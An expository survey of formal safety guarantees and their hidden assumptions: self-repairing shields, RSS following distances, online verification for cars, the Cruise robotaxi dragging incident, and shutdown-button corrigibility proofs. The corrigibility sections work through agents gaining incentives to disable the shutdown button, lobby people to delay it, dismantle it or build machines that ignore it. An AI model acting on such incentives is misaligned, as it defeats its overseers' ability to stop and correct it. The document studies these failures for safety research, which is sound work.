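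In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) let a program change the formulas. Their main example is a mine pump that must run after the water has been high and must be off after a sensor has detected methane, which could explode. The original specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, no action satisfies both rules.

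A monitor watches for broken assumptions. When it finds one, it pauses the agent, and a repair program takes over:

1. Weaken the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
2. Check whether a controller for the original guarantees still exists. If so, compute the new shield.
3. Otherwise, weaken the guarantees too, and compute the shield for those.

For the mine, the repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. Georgescu and colleagues also wanted the high water to be cleared eventually. No controller can guarantee that if methane may be present forever, just as no robot can get through a door that stays shut, so they added the assumption that the mine is again and again free of methane for two steps in a row. An assumption of this kind didn't help the robot with its two-turn crossing, but it is enough for the pump, which can stop when methane appears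 and try again without harm.

They trained agents under the original assumption and then tested them in a mine where high water and methane could coincide:

| Controller | Success in training | Success in the changed mine | Reward in the changed mine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from the original specification | 1.00 | 0.00 | −821 |
| Fixed, from the repaired specification | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
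| Learner with a fixed shield for both rules | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| Learner with the self-repairing shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |

The self-repairing shield kept the rules with little loss of reward, but these were the repaired rules, so leaving the pump off in high water counts as correct if there is methane. A mine operator would probably want that. In general, though, a program that may weaken its own guarantees needs a person to decide which of them it must never weaken. In a second test, on the submarine game *Seaquest*, oxygen began to run out twice as fast below a certain level. The repair gave up some of the divers the submarine was supposed to reach, but kept the rule that it must never run out of oxygen.

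Like execution monitoring, the repair starts only after something has broken an assumption, which is too late for a robot already in the doorway.

A designer can also assume from the start that the others will do their worst. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this in a small grid where an adversary tries to catch the agent. Software builds a model of the game from the program that runs the grid, then calculates the lowest probability of being caught that the agent can guarantee against the adversary's best play. The user doesn't have to write or inspect the model. This is convenient in a simulation, where the program defines everything that can happen. A storeroom has no such program, and a reviewer would notice a missing cause by reading the model.

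A guarantee that assumes the worst also holds when other people learn. If a colleague finds out that the robot always stops for people and so walks in front of it more often, the game already allowed those moves. A shield based on how often people used to step out would underestimate the risk. A self-repairing shield can weaken its guarantees when an assumption is broken, so a person who learns this and wants the robot out of the way could keep breaking assumptions until the robot no longer has to deliver anything. Georgescu and colleagues leave adversarial and multi-agent settings to later work.

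## A driverless car among other drivers

A car on a three-lane motorway can have others in front of it, behind it and on both sides. If those cars may do anything, it's impossible to prove that the car in the middle will avoid a collision, because it can't stop its neighbours from driving into it. A car could meet that standard only by never leaving the car park. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, therefore try to prove only that a driverless car never causes an accident, given certain bounds on what everybody else does.

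Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't think testing can replace a proof of safety. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, and they assume the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating this on the road would take about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles an hour, and any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Simulation doesn't solve the problem, because other drivers react to the car. A new version of the software may very occasionally do something odd that confuses people around the car, and a simulator that predicted the old version's accidents well may not include their reaction.

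### The gap to the car in front

Their model, *responsibility-sensitive safety* or RSS, turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It has five rules:

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't take right of way that others haven't given you.
4. Take care where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid an accident without causing another one, do so.

The first rule becomes a minimum distance. Suppose a follower drives at speed v_r behind a leader at speed v_f, and needs ρ seconds to respond. In the worst case that the model permits, three things happen:

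- The leader brakes at a_max,brake until it stops, which takes it v_f² / (2·a_max,brake) further.
- The follower hasn't noticed yet and accelerates at a_max,accel for ρ seconds. It covers v_r·ρ + ½·a_max,accel·ρ² and reaches the speed v_r + ρ·a_max,accel.
- The follower then brakes at only a_min,brake, and covers (v_r + ρ·a_max,accel)² / (2·a_min,brake) before it stops.

The gap has to make up the difference:

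d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_max,accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_max,accel)² / (2·a_min,brake) − v_f² / (2·a_max,brake)

If the result is negative, d_min is 0. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, so one also has to rule out a collision before then. While the leader is faster, the gap grows. Because the leader brakes harder, once the follower is faster it stays faster, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

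Let both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s. The follower may accelerate by 2 m/s² and brakes by at least 4 m/s², while the leader brakes by at most 8 m/s². Then:

d_min = 10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 m

If the leader hits a fallen tree and stops at once, the formula can no longer subtract its 25 m braking distance, and the follower needs a gap of about 65 m. A follower that has kept only the 40 m and does no more than the model requires hits the leader at about 14 m/s, or 51 km/h. If it instead holds its speed and then brakes at 8 m/s², it stops after 35 m and avoids the crash, but the proof does not guarantee that it can brake that hard.

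Without the assumption about the leader's brakes, the gap would have to be 25 m longer, and the lane would carry fewer cars. If cars are 5 m long, a lane at this speed carries about 1,590 cars an hour with gaps of 40 m and about 1,020 with gaps of 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject the longer gap for this reason, writing that treating every car in front as if it stood still would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

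To prove that a car stays safe for a whole journey, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also specify what it must do when the gap becomes too short. They call a situation *dangerous* when the gap is shorter than d_min, and require a *proper response*. The follower must start braking within ρ seconds, by at least a_min,brake, and continue until the danger is over. If it stops before then, it must stay stopped until the danger is over. The proof is by induction. The journey starts without danger. When danger begins, the gap has only just fallen below d_min, so the proper response either ends the danger or stops the follower before it hits anything. A stopped follower sets off again only when the situation is no longer dangerous, and the argument repeats.

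In this model, every driver may change the state at any moment, within the bounds. The proof still doesn't require checking the billions of possible histories that a planner would have to check, because the worst thing the leader can do is brake as hard as the bounds permit, and the formula covers that and anything milder. The follower can also calculate its response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest result. This depends on choosing rules that don't conflict. If a car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one neighbour and brake for another.

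*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine decisions with continuous motion, to repeat the proof for driving along a lane. The program verifies that the premises rule out a collision, but it can't verify the premise that the car ahead brakes by at most 8 m/s². If that car brakes harder, the induction fails and there may be an accident, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge.

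The promise never to cause an accident also needs a definition of causing one. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) defines a car as responsible if it broke the policy between the start of the danger and the crash. The theorem that a car following the policy is never responsible holds under this definition. But once the model includes delays, the two cars may identify different moments as the start of the danger, and it isn't obvious that every accident has such a moment.

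### Driving only where an escape remains

RSS derives a formula for each type of encounter in advance. *Online verification* instead checks each planned movement while the car is driving. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) compute the set of places the car could occupy over the next moments and the set the other road users could occupy. If the two sets never overlap, the plan is safe for all the behaviours included in the model.

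These sets grow quickly. A pedestrian who walks at no more than 2 m/s can be anywhere within 2 m after one second and within 10 m after five, so a car that needed a clear road for its entire plan would hardly move in town. Pek and Althoff (2020), in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, require only that the car always have a way out. Their program repeats these steps several times a second:

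1. Take the movement that the ordinary planner wants. It may come from any program, including a learned one.
2. Compute every position that the others could reach by lawful movements.
3. Find the last moment on the intended path from which the car can still brake or swerve out of reach of all those positions, and end in a state that it can keep safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place.
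4. Approve the path up to that moment, with the escape manoeuvre attached.
5. If there is no such manoeuvre, carry on with the path and the escape approved last time.

The car starts at a standstill, which the method counts as safe. After that it always has an escape, because it has either a new approved path or the old one, whose escape already allowed for everything the other drivers might lawfully do. Chrpa and colleagues' underwater robot moves between safe states in much the same way, but it can float in one indefinitely while it plans, which a car travelling at 50 km/h can't do.

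Pek and Althoff made 127 test drives with a BMW. In one series, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car swerve from side to side, but the car still stopped in front of a foam dummy of another car. In other runs, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, or a foam pedestrian stood beside the lane while the computer simulated it walking out. There were no collisions. The other road users in these tests moved within the model's limits, so a collision would have meant a fault in the program or the car's controls. The tests show that a real car can carry out the escapes in time, but they provide little evidence about whether the limits are right.

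They also wanted to know how often the method would interrupt normal driving. A person drove four times along a 17 km route near Munich, and the program checked the recordings afterwards. On the drive with the most interruptions, it approved 6,056 of 6,157 movements and would have stepped in 101 times:

| Reason for stepping in | Cases | Justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car in front | 26 | yes |
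| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly on the road | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 | no |
| Solver failed to find an existing escape | 14 | no |
| Another car drove off the edge of the map | 7 | no |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. In the 33 cases of missing rules, the program was too careful because, without right-of-way rules, it had to assume that oncoming cars might turn across the driver's path. Leaving out something that other drivers must not do causes a false alarm. A reviewer with limited time should look instead for things they might do that were left out, because the proof doesn't cover those cases.

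Pek and Althoff object that RSS can't give strong guarantees because it relies on other people following common-sense rules, but their own guarantee relies on other people following the law. The two methods are similar for a car following another. Pek and Althoff's distance formula leaves out the acceleration during the response time, and with the values above it gives 10 + 50 − 25 = 35 m. It subtracts the same 25 m for the leader's braking, so it fails in the same way when the leader hits a tree. They write that if somebody ahead crashes into a queue of traffic, the car behind isn't accountable for what follows, which may settle liability but doesn't prevent a collision.

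### A standard list of assumptions

Both methods need figures for how fast other people move, turn and brake. If every company chose its own list of behaviours to allow for, one of them might leave out cyclists. IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, addressed this in 2022 with IEEE 2846. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the standard contains a minimum set of assumptions about the reasonably foreseeable movements of other road users in an initial set of driving scenarios. Developers of safety models have to consider these assumptions, which cover pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, as well as vehicles with and without human drivers.

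The aim is to keep the car safe without restricting its driving more than necessary, which is the same trade-off as between 40 m and 65 m. A shared list helps a reviewer check whether a company's model leaves out any causes, because the reviewer can compare the two line by line. Choosing the numbers is a separate task, covered by a companion document, IEEE 3321, which was published as a recommended practice (IEEE, 2024). It describes ways to find values for a particular situation, update them as the situation develops, and validate them by examining how the safety model then behaves. According to the scope statement on the IEEE working group's page, complying with IEEE 3321 doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

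### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated driverless taxis in San Francisco. After one of them dragged a pedestrian along the road, Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review the events and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combines the timelines from the two reports. He recommends assuming that both reports show the company in the best possible light, and notes that Exponent's is heavily redacted.

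The woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. Times are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | She steps onto the crossing. The robotaxi is moving off from a traffic light at 9 km/h. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has accelerated to 22 km/h. |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic forces her to stop in the next lane, in front of a Nissan. |
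| −2.9 | The Nissan, with a human driver, hits her at 35 km/h. |
| −2.0 | The robotaxi's software loses track of her, apart from brief detections. |
| −0.8 | She enters the robotaxi's lane 6.6 m ahead of it. It is driving at 30 km/h. |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering. |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her and then runs over her. |
| 1.8 | It stops, and a twentieth of a second later starts to pull over. |
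| 8.8 | It stops for good, after dragging her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h. |

She survived with severe injuries, and the driver of the Nissan fled. Koopman's account mentions no formal proof for the Cruise software, so the accident doesn't refute RSS or Pek and Althoff's theorem. But it does test the three premises that such a proof, like the storeroom robot's, would need: a correct starting state, actions that have their listed effects, and no outside change to the facts the proof relies on.

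The third premise failed in the first collision, when another driver's Nissan knocked a woman into a lane that had been empty. Some Cruise staff called the idea that their software should have kept track of her an "insane hypothetical". A bound on how pedestrians move wouldn't have helped much, because Pek and Althoff's tests used a top speed of 2 m/s and the Nissan hit the woman at almost 10 m/s. A check that treats each neighbour separately would also have missed the danger, which came from two neighbours colliding. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi's software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility that they might collide.

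The other driver's actions don't fully explain the first impact. According to Exponent's analysis, the robotaxi would have avoided the pedestrian if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. Under the RSS values used above, the impact would count as unavoidable, because they give a stopping distance of 15 m at 30 km/h and she was 6.6 m away. Assuming modest braking is cautious for setting a car's following distance but lenient for judging whether the car could have avoided a crash. The fifth rule of RSS requires the car to do what it can even after somebody else has broken the rules, so a reviewer should judge compliance with that rule by what the car's brakes can really do.

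The dragging had a different cause, a false premise about the starting state. The software had classified the collision as a blow to the side of the car, according to the recall report published by NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator. Pulling over was supposed to bring the car into a *minimal risk condition*, the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of another crash. Clearing the lane can be sensible after a blow to the side, but here a person was under the car, and pulling over dragged them along the road.

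The assumption about other people held between the first stop and the last. Nobody else had to do anything for the harm to occur, and a perfect forecast of the surrounding traffic wouldn't have prevented it. Exponent found no hardware or software failure. Koopman calls the problem a functional insufficiency, meaning that the design was inadequate for the situation.

The premise about the effects of actions failed partway through the manoeuvre, and this limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, a front wheel spun, and the software detected that the car wasn't moving as commanded. It slowed the car to a stop without recognising that somebody was trapped. Without this check, which was in effect execution monitoring, the car might have dragged her for up to 30 m.

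Koopman proposes that the car stay where it is after a collision until a person has assessed the situation. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact and could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already moving. A short wait would have blocked a lane for a little longer. Koopman suggests that public pressure over stranded Cruise cars holding up traffic may have encouraged the company to design its cars to pull over. In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles because it could make a car pull over after a collision when the car should remain stationary, according to NHTSA's summary of its investigation.

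In a method such as Pek and Althoff's, the standstill at the end of an escape manoeuvre counts as safe if the car has correctly worked out what is around it, and the manoeuvre has to be safe from the car's actual state. After a collision, the sensors may be damaged or covered, and the person most at risk may be outside their view. The robotaxi's bodywork hid much of the woman from its laser scanners, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

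### Who chooses the bounds

The assumptions that a car ahead brakes at no more than 8 m/s² and that a pedestrian walks at no more than 2 m/s are chosen, not proved. The company that wants to sell the driverless car has a reason to choose low limits, since they allow shorter gaps and faster journeys. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the values are a choice and want regulators to make it. They expect different values for wet roads and ice.

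The usual reply is that people can at least audit a stated bound. IEEE's working group argues that formal models make a car's decisions more transparent because people can verify them. This seems right, but limited. An inspector can compare 8 m/s² with measurements of modern brakes and calculate that a leader braking at 10 m/s² would require another 5 m. Nobody can do that with a learned driving program whose assumptions about the car in front are spread over millions of parameters. After a crash, investigators can also check whether somebody exceeded a bound or the car failed to respond properly.

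But an audit of numbers covers only the behaviours on the list. An inspector could have approved every speed and braking limit for the woman and the Nissan separately without asking what happens if one hits the other. Koopman advises developers not to let their opinions about which scenarios are reasonable override methodical safety engineering. In practice, this means searching accident records for events that exceed the bounds and deciding what the car should do after such an event.

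More recent work keeps the same structure and applies it to newer planners. *SanDRA* (2025) lets a language model choose driving actions and checks them with reachable sets. It uses the most likely movements of other vehicles to check which options comply with traffic rules, but uses the full set of possible movements to decide where the car must not go. It also keeps a fail-safe manoeuvre ready in parallel. This division is sensible because a wrong prediction of the likely movement may make the ride less comfortable or break a traffic rule, but the safety check doesn't depend on that prediction. IEEE approved an amendment to its list of assumptions in 2025.

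*Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (2025) also puts upper and lower bounds on what the car observes, so the calculation allows for errors in measuring where other vehicles are as well as for what their drivers may decide. This makes the premise about the starting state part of the proof, where a reviewer can examine it. The bounds help when the software's estimate of a pedestrian's position is off by half a metre, but they wouldn't have helped in San Francisco after the first impact, because the software no longer had any estimate of the pedestrian's position.

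## A shutdown button the planner does not expect to be pressed

In San Francisco, the robotaxi's software failed to allow for another driver's action. Some designers of shutdown buttons propose deliberately leaving an outside event, a person pressing the button, out of the planner's model, because a planner that expects a press may get a higher score by preventing it.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it finishes a task and 0 if somebody presses its shutdown button first. The chance of a press is 30%, and the agent can give up 1 point to disable the button.

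| Planner's model | Leave the button alone | Disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| Includes the press | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Leaves out the press | 10 | 10 − 1 = 9 |

If the planner's model includes the press, disabling the button is the better plan whenever the chance of a press is above 10%. If the model leaves the press out, disabling the button wastes 1. The real button works in both cases, since only the planner's model has changed. The second model relies on the sole-cause assumption, which the designer knows is false for the button.

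### Compensation for being switched off

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, gets the same result by changing the agent's utility function instead of deleting the event. He imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns against people. Let X be a random event that sets off the explosives if its outcome is 1 and does nothing if it is 0, and let u be the AI's original utility function. The new function v equals u except in worlds ω where X = 1. There it is:

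v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

U(E₁) is the average of u over all worlds that have the same history up to X and in which X = 1. U(E₀) is the same average for X = 0. In the example, a press now gives 0 − 0 + 10 = 10, so leaving the button alone is worth 10 whatever the chance of a press, and disabling it is still worth 9. Armstrong proves that, until X happens, an agent that maximises v makes the same decisions whatever the probability of X = 1.

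He recommends using something like a quantum measurement for X, partly because its probability stays constant and partly because the AI can't work out in advance that X = 0 is impossible. If it could, the formula would average over worlds that can't occur, which means dividing zero by zero. A person's decision to press a button is less suitable because it depends on what the agent does.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, allow for this. They call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. In their model, the agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. Its first action may change the probability of a press. They want a utility function that meets five requirements:

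1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause one.
4. It builds other agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal, U_N.

A fixed reward x for shutting down is hard to get right. In the example, leaving the button alone is now worth 7 + 0.3x, so the agent does better by disabling it if x is below about 6.7. If the agent can also press the button itself, with a penalty of 1, doing so is worth x − 1 and is the best option if x is above about 11.4. As the penalties for disabling and pressing the button approach zero, the safe range shrinks towards exactly 10. The right value of x also changes whenever the reward the agent can expect from continuing changes.

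Soares and colleagues therefore use a variation on Armstrong's method, in which the compensation depends on the agent's first action a₁. If U_S is the utility function for shutting down, they add to it:

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

They prove that the agent shuts down after the button is pressed, and that before then it acts exactly like an agent that maximises U_N and believes the button will not be pressed. It will therefore give up nothing to make a press more or less likely. But they also prove that their function fails the fourth requirement, and give an example in which it fails the third.

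### Deleting the press is different from assuming it away

In the example, a coin toss decides whether the agent gets 10 (heads) or 0 (tails). The agent can just watch, or it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. Because of the compensation, the agent evaluates both plans as if the button will not be pressed. Watching is then worth 5. But if the arm is in place and the button is not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so building the arm is worth 10 and the agent builds it.

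Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve this. Suppose the model includes the coin, the arm and the press, but the press has no effect. The coin then lands tails half the time with or without the arm, so both plans are worth 5, and even a slight penalty for building the arm is a reason not to build it. The opening example doesn't reveal the difference because the press there is unrelated to how much the task is worth.

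*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) uses such a model. Its agent acts and gathers data in a *learning world*, and constructs a *planning world* from what it has learned. People in the planning world may press the stop button, but the agent there keeps running. The agent computes the best policy for the planning world and follows it in the learning world, where a press does stop it. It has no direct incentive to prevent a press, because a press in the planning world does not stop it.

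### Holtman's proofs and their conditions

Holtman (2019) had already reached similar behaviour with compensation terms. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* simulates an agent running a car factory. The agent gets 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button, after which it loses 2 points for each petrol car. The people will press the button after six steps, but the agent can lobby them to wait. If it lobbies for one step, it makes nine petrol cars instead of ten and so loses 2 points. If this delays the press by one step, it gains about 10 points, because it can make ten more petrol cars instead of ten electric ones. Without compensation, the agent lobbied for a delay whenever it had any lobbying power. With compensation, it built petrol cars for six steps and electric ones after the press, however effective lobbying would have been.

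Holtman proves that, in a broad range of worlds, the agent acts before the press exactly as its normal reward function requires, and afterwards exactly as the new one requires. Other people may change the state in this model. It treats them, their institutions and the weather alike, as processes that affect the probability of the next state. The proof has three conditions:

- The agent's best actions must include one that leaves its reward function intact.
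- The rewards mustn't depend on which reward function the agent is running.
- Nothing else in the world may react to which function is stored in the agent.

The third is an assumption about the environment, and it would fail if people could read the stored function and treated the agent differently because of it. An improved design in the same paper doesn't need this assumption. But Holtman also describes a weasel that nobody can stop from chewing the agent's wiring, and concludes that no design is corrigible in every possible world.

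In a later design, people can replace the reward function repeatedly through an input terminal. Holtman (2020) proves in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* that this agent always chooses its actions as if its current reward function will never change. If the terminal is sufficiently isolated from the rest of the world, the agent is also indifferent to who or what controls it. This indifference is useful when the owners are at the terminal, but it gives the agent no reason to keep an intruder away.

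### What the agent has no reason to look after

Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists three requirements for a switch between two utility functions, and the first is that the AI should want to preserve the switch. An agent that plans as if the button did nothing has no such motive, and leaves the button alone only because disabling it would lower its expected utility. If leaving the button alone were worth 10, and taking its parts to use in the task brought a net gain of 1, dismantling it would be worth 11 and the agent would do so. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) raises the same possibility for a simple form of indifference.

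Holtman tested how much this depends on the effect on car production. If pressing or disabling the button reduced that step's production by 1%, his agent did neither. If it made no difference to production, the agent was indifferent, and if it raised production by 1%, the agent pressed or disabled the button. His remedy is to ensure that interference lowers production. In the 2021 paper, Holtman adds that the terminal should be far from the factory, and that the agent should have a cheaper supply of spare parts nearby.

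Holtman also suggests placing sensors around the agent's computer and imposing a large penalty for any object that enters the protected zone. This penalty applies no matter who causes the change, as does a side-effect penalty measured from the starting state. He warns that a very large penalty gives the agent a reason to build defences around the zone, and these might endanger bystanders.

The agent may also build machines that don't stop when the shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes the control software for heavy construction machinery. Making the machinery obey the button takes some effort, and the agent won't make even the smallest effort, however low the utility U_S assigns to machinery that keeps running, because the compensation cancels that loss. *Human Control* (2023) proves that utility indifference can give people a form of reliable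 control over shutdown, but the proof depends on assuming that the agent will still be able to obey, whatever it did earlier.

Holtman's 2019 reply adds a term that subtracts 10,000 points in any state from which an agent with the post-press reward function could earn less than 5. In his simulation, the agent had two equally expensive options for a second assembly line, and this term was enough to make it choose the one that could be stopped. The term doesn't cover a line that makes only petrol engines, because the reward function counts finished cars. Holtman expects that agents will usually keep control of what they build because they may need it for something else later. That is plausible for a factory, but his proof doesn't establish it, and in 2021 he still described the general problem of stopping sub-agents that an agent builds as unsolved.

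Finally, the agent plans badly for the time after the press. Holtman's agent knows exactly when the press will come, but still gives up a step of production just before the press to build a faster petrol line that it never uses. In another run, some process was going to disable electric-car production at step 10. The agent could have prevented this at step 3 by making one fewer car, but it didn't, and after the press it made electric cars for three steps and then nothing. The 10,000-point term corrects this too, by making the agent preserve the equipment it will need after a press.

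Disconnecting the button in the planning world can also distort the agent's predictions about people. Holtman reports simulations in which the people in that world attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work. Real people have a working terminal and no such reason to attack, but the agent still acts on a plan made for a world where people attack it. A realistic model of people can therefore make leaving out the button's effect a bigger problem.

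### Keeping the person in the model

The opening calculation assumes that the task is worth 10 even when people want to stop it. Suppose they press the button only in the 30% of cases where finishing the task would do harm, worth −L. Leaving the button alone is still worth 7, but disabling it is now worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3L − 1, which is at most 6. This is the idea behind the *off-switch game* of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, in which the agent is unsure of its objective and treats a press as information about it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the incentive to keep the switch depends on how informative the human's decision is and whether the agent could get the same information elsewhere. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), a later version by Garber and colleagues shows that private information can lead even an agent with the right goals to resist shutdown.

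Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes the human a second player too, but doesn't rely on the agent being unsure. In each round, the agent can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait. If it waits, the human answers ON or OFF. The agent's utility is a weighted sum of five terms, with weights α₁ to α₅ in descending order: waiting for the human, keeping the switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. If B is the most the task can gain or lose, one of the conditions on the weights is:

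2α₁ > 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅

The left side is the difference between waiting and acting without permission. The right side is the most that truthfulness, caution and the task could together add in favour of acting. With B = 10, α₃ = 22, α₄ = 21 and α₅ = 1, the right side is 85, so α₁ = 43 is enough. In the opening example, the task alone would still favour disabling the button by 9 to 7, but the weight on waiting is large enough to override that difference.

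Nayebi proves that the agent's best policy in a single round is always to wait, tell the truth and preserve the switch, even if the human makes mistakes. The human is guaranteed to benefit only if they answer OFF whenever the action is expected to do more harm than shutting down. The human cannot intervene while an approved action is under way, so a round for the storeroom robot would have to be much shorter than a crossing, or nobody could stop it in the doorway.

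Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 against adding penalties to an agent that still has a reason to resist, because it may look for something the penalties don't cover. Nayebi accepts that the remaining difficulty is learning the five terms accurately, and offers a theorem for many rounds that allows for errors in them. Its conditions are very restrictive. The theorem requires three safety margins, each larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of the next round relative to the current one and M is the sum α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One of these margins can't exceed α₄, which is less than a quarter of M, so γ has to be below 1/9. An agent that gives the next round so little weight can hardly plan ahead. Even with γ = 0.1, the bound on the probability of failure over ten rounds contains a factor of about 1.1 billion, so the single-round theorem is much more useful.

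Both theorems assume that nobody rewrites the agent. Nayebi proves that if somebody might have rewritten it, no program can decide in every case whether the altered agent will ever break the rules. Such a program would also solve the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Checking a fixed number of steps is feasible, but the result doesn't cover what the agent does afterward.

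## Guaranteed safe AI: proofs relative to a world model

Nayebi's theorems cover agents that maximise one particular sum of five terms. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to certify any AI system, whatever its designers built it from. In their scheme, the system never acts on the world directly. A separate program has to approve each output first, and it approves only what it can show to be safe enough. They call this family of approaches *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three components:

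- The *world model* is a mathematical description of what would happen in the world as a result of the AI's output.
- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* calculates whether, or with what probability, the AI meets the specification in the world model, and produces a certificate that other people can check.

For an AI that designs DNA, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease. The verifier would let a sequence through only if the risk of harmful uses stayed below a chosen bound.

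Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't give this kind of assurance, because testers may miss a failure that users find. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but people got round its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results may also stop holding once other people react to the system, the problem Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised for driverless cars.

Jeannette Wing, a co-author of the paper, gives the general form of the claim to be proved in *Trustworthy AI* (2020) as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that system M has property P in environment E. If the description of E is inaccurate, the proof may not apply to the real environment.

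### Where the other people are

By the definition of guaranteed safe AI, the world model should cover all potential future effects "of the AI system and its environment" that matter to the specification, and overestimate them if feasible. This rules out the sole-cause assumption wherever somebody else could cause the harm. The formal version of the definition is less strict. It describes a world model as a function:

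m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S))

S is the set of states, A the set of the AI's actions and O the set of observations. Δ stands for probability distributions and P for sets of them. Like γ in the classical model, m takes a state and one of the agent's own actions, with no input for what a colleague does. But γ returns one next state, while m returns a set of probability distributions. The modeller can use these distributions to account for the colleague's behaviour, but doesn't have to. If every set contains a single distribution that gives one state probability 1, m is the same as γ.

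The paper's sketches of applications differ in whether the world model covers what others do. For a driverless car, it includes the behaviour of other agents, and for a program that translates code, it includes what an attacker can and can't do. For a household robot, the specification requires that no human come to harm, but the world model lists only home layouts, tasks and the robot's own constraints. The sketch is a few lines long, so leaving out people's actions may mean little, but a reviewer should check whether a finished model leaves them out too.

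Dalrymple and colleagues also expect people and other AI systems to attack certified systems. They advise designers to assume that powerful AI will create unprecedented situations.

### Three ways to represent a colleague

Suppose the storeroom robot crosses the doorway 100 times, and there is an accident if the colleague closes the door during a crossing. The bound that a verifier can certify depends on how the model represents the colleague:

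| Assumption about each crossing | Certified bound on the risk of an accident in 100 crossings |
|---|---|
| The colleague closes the door with probability 0.001 | 9.5% |
| The probability is unknown but never above 0.005 | 39% |
| The colleague may close the door at any time | 100% |

The 9.5% is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰. It is wrong if the colleague closes the door more often than assumed, even though it looks like the best certificate.

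The 39% is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, an upper bound that holds for every probability distribution in which the chance of a closing never exceeds 0.005, whatever has happened before. Within that limit, it remains correct if the colleague's habits change from day to day or if the colleague reacts to the robot. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) recommends a related technique for models learned from data, in which each probability becomes a range.

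In the last row, the model contains a set of possible behaviours without probabilities, and the verifier has to check each of them, as in reactive synthesis. Dalrymple et al. suggest modelling humans this way because they doubt that anyone can build an accurate, readable model of a person. The method needs no data about the colleague, but it gives the robot either a very strong certificate or none. With an open doorway, the bound is 100%, which is worthless. If the robot latches the door open before it crosses, the bound drops to zero and holds for every colleague who can't undo the latch. Worst-case models are therefore most useful where an engineer can remove the dangerous behaviour. Elsewhere, a range of probabilities at least gives people a figure to argue about.

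None of these models covers a trolley that rolls into the door if nobody has listed trolleys. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for such mistakes with a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model will be safe for n real steps with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

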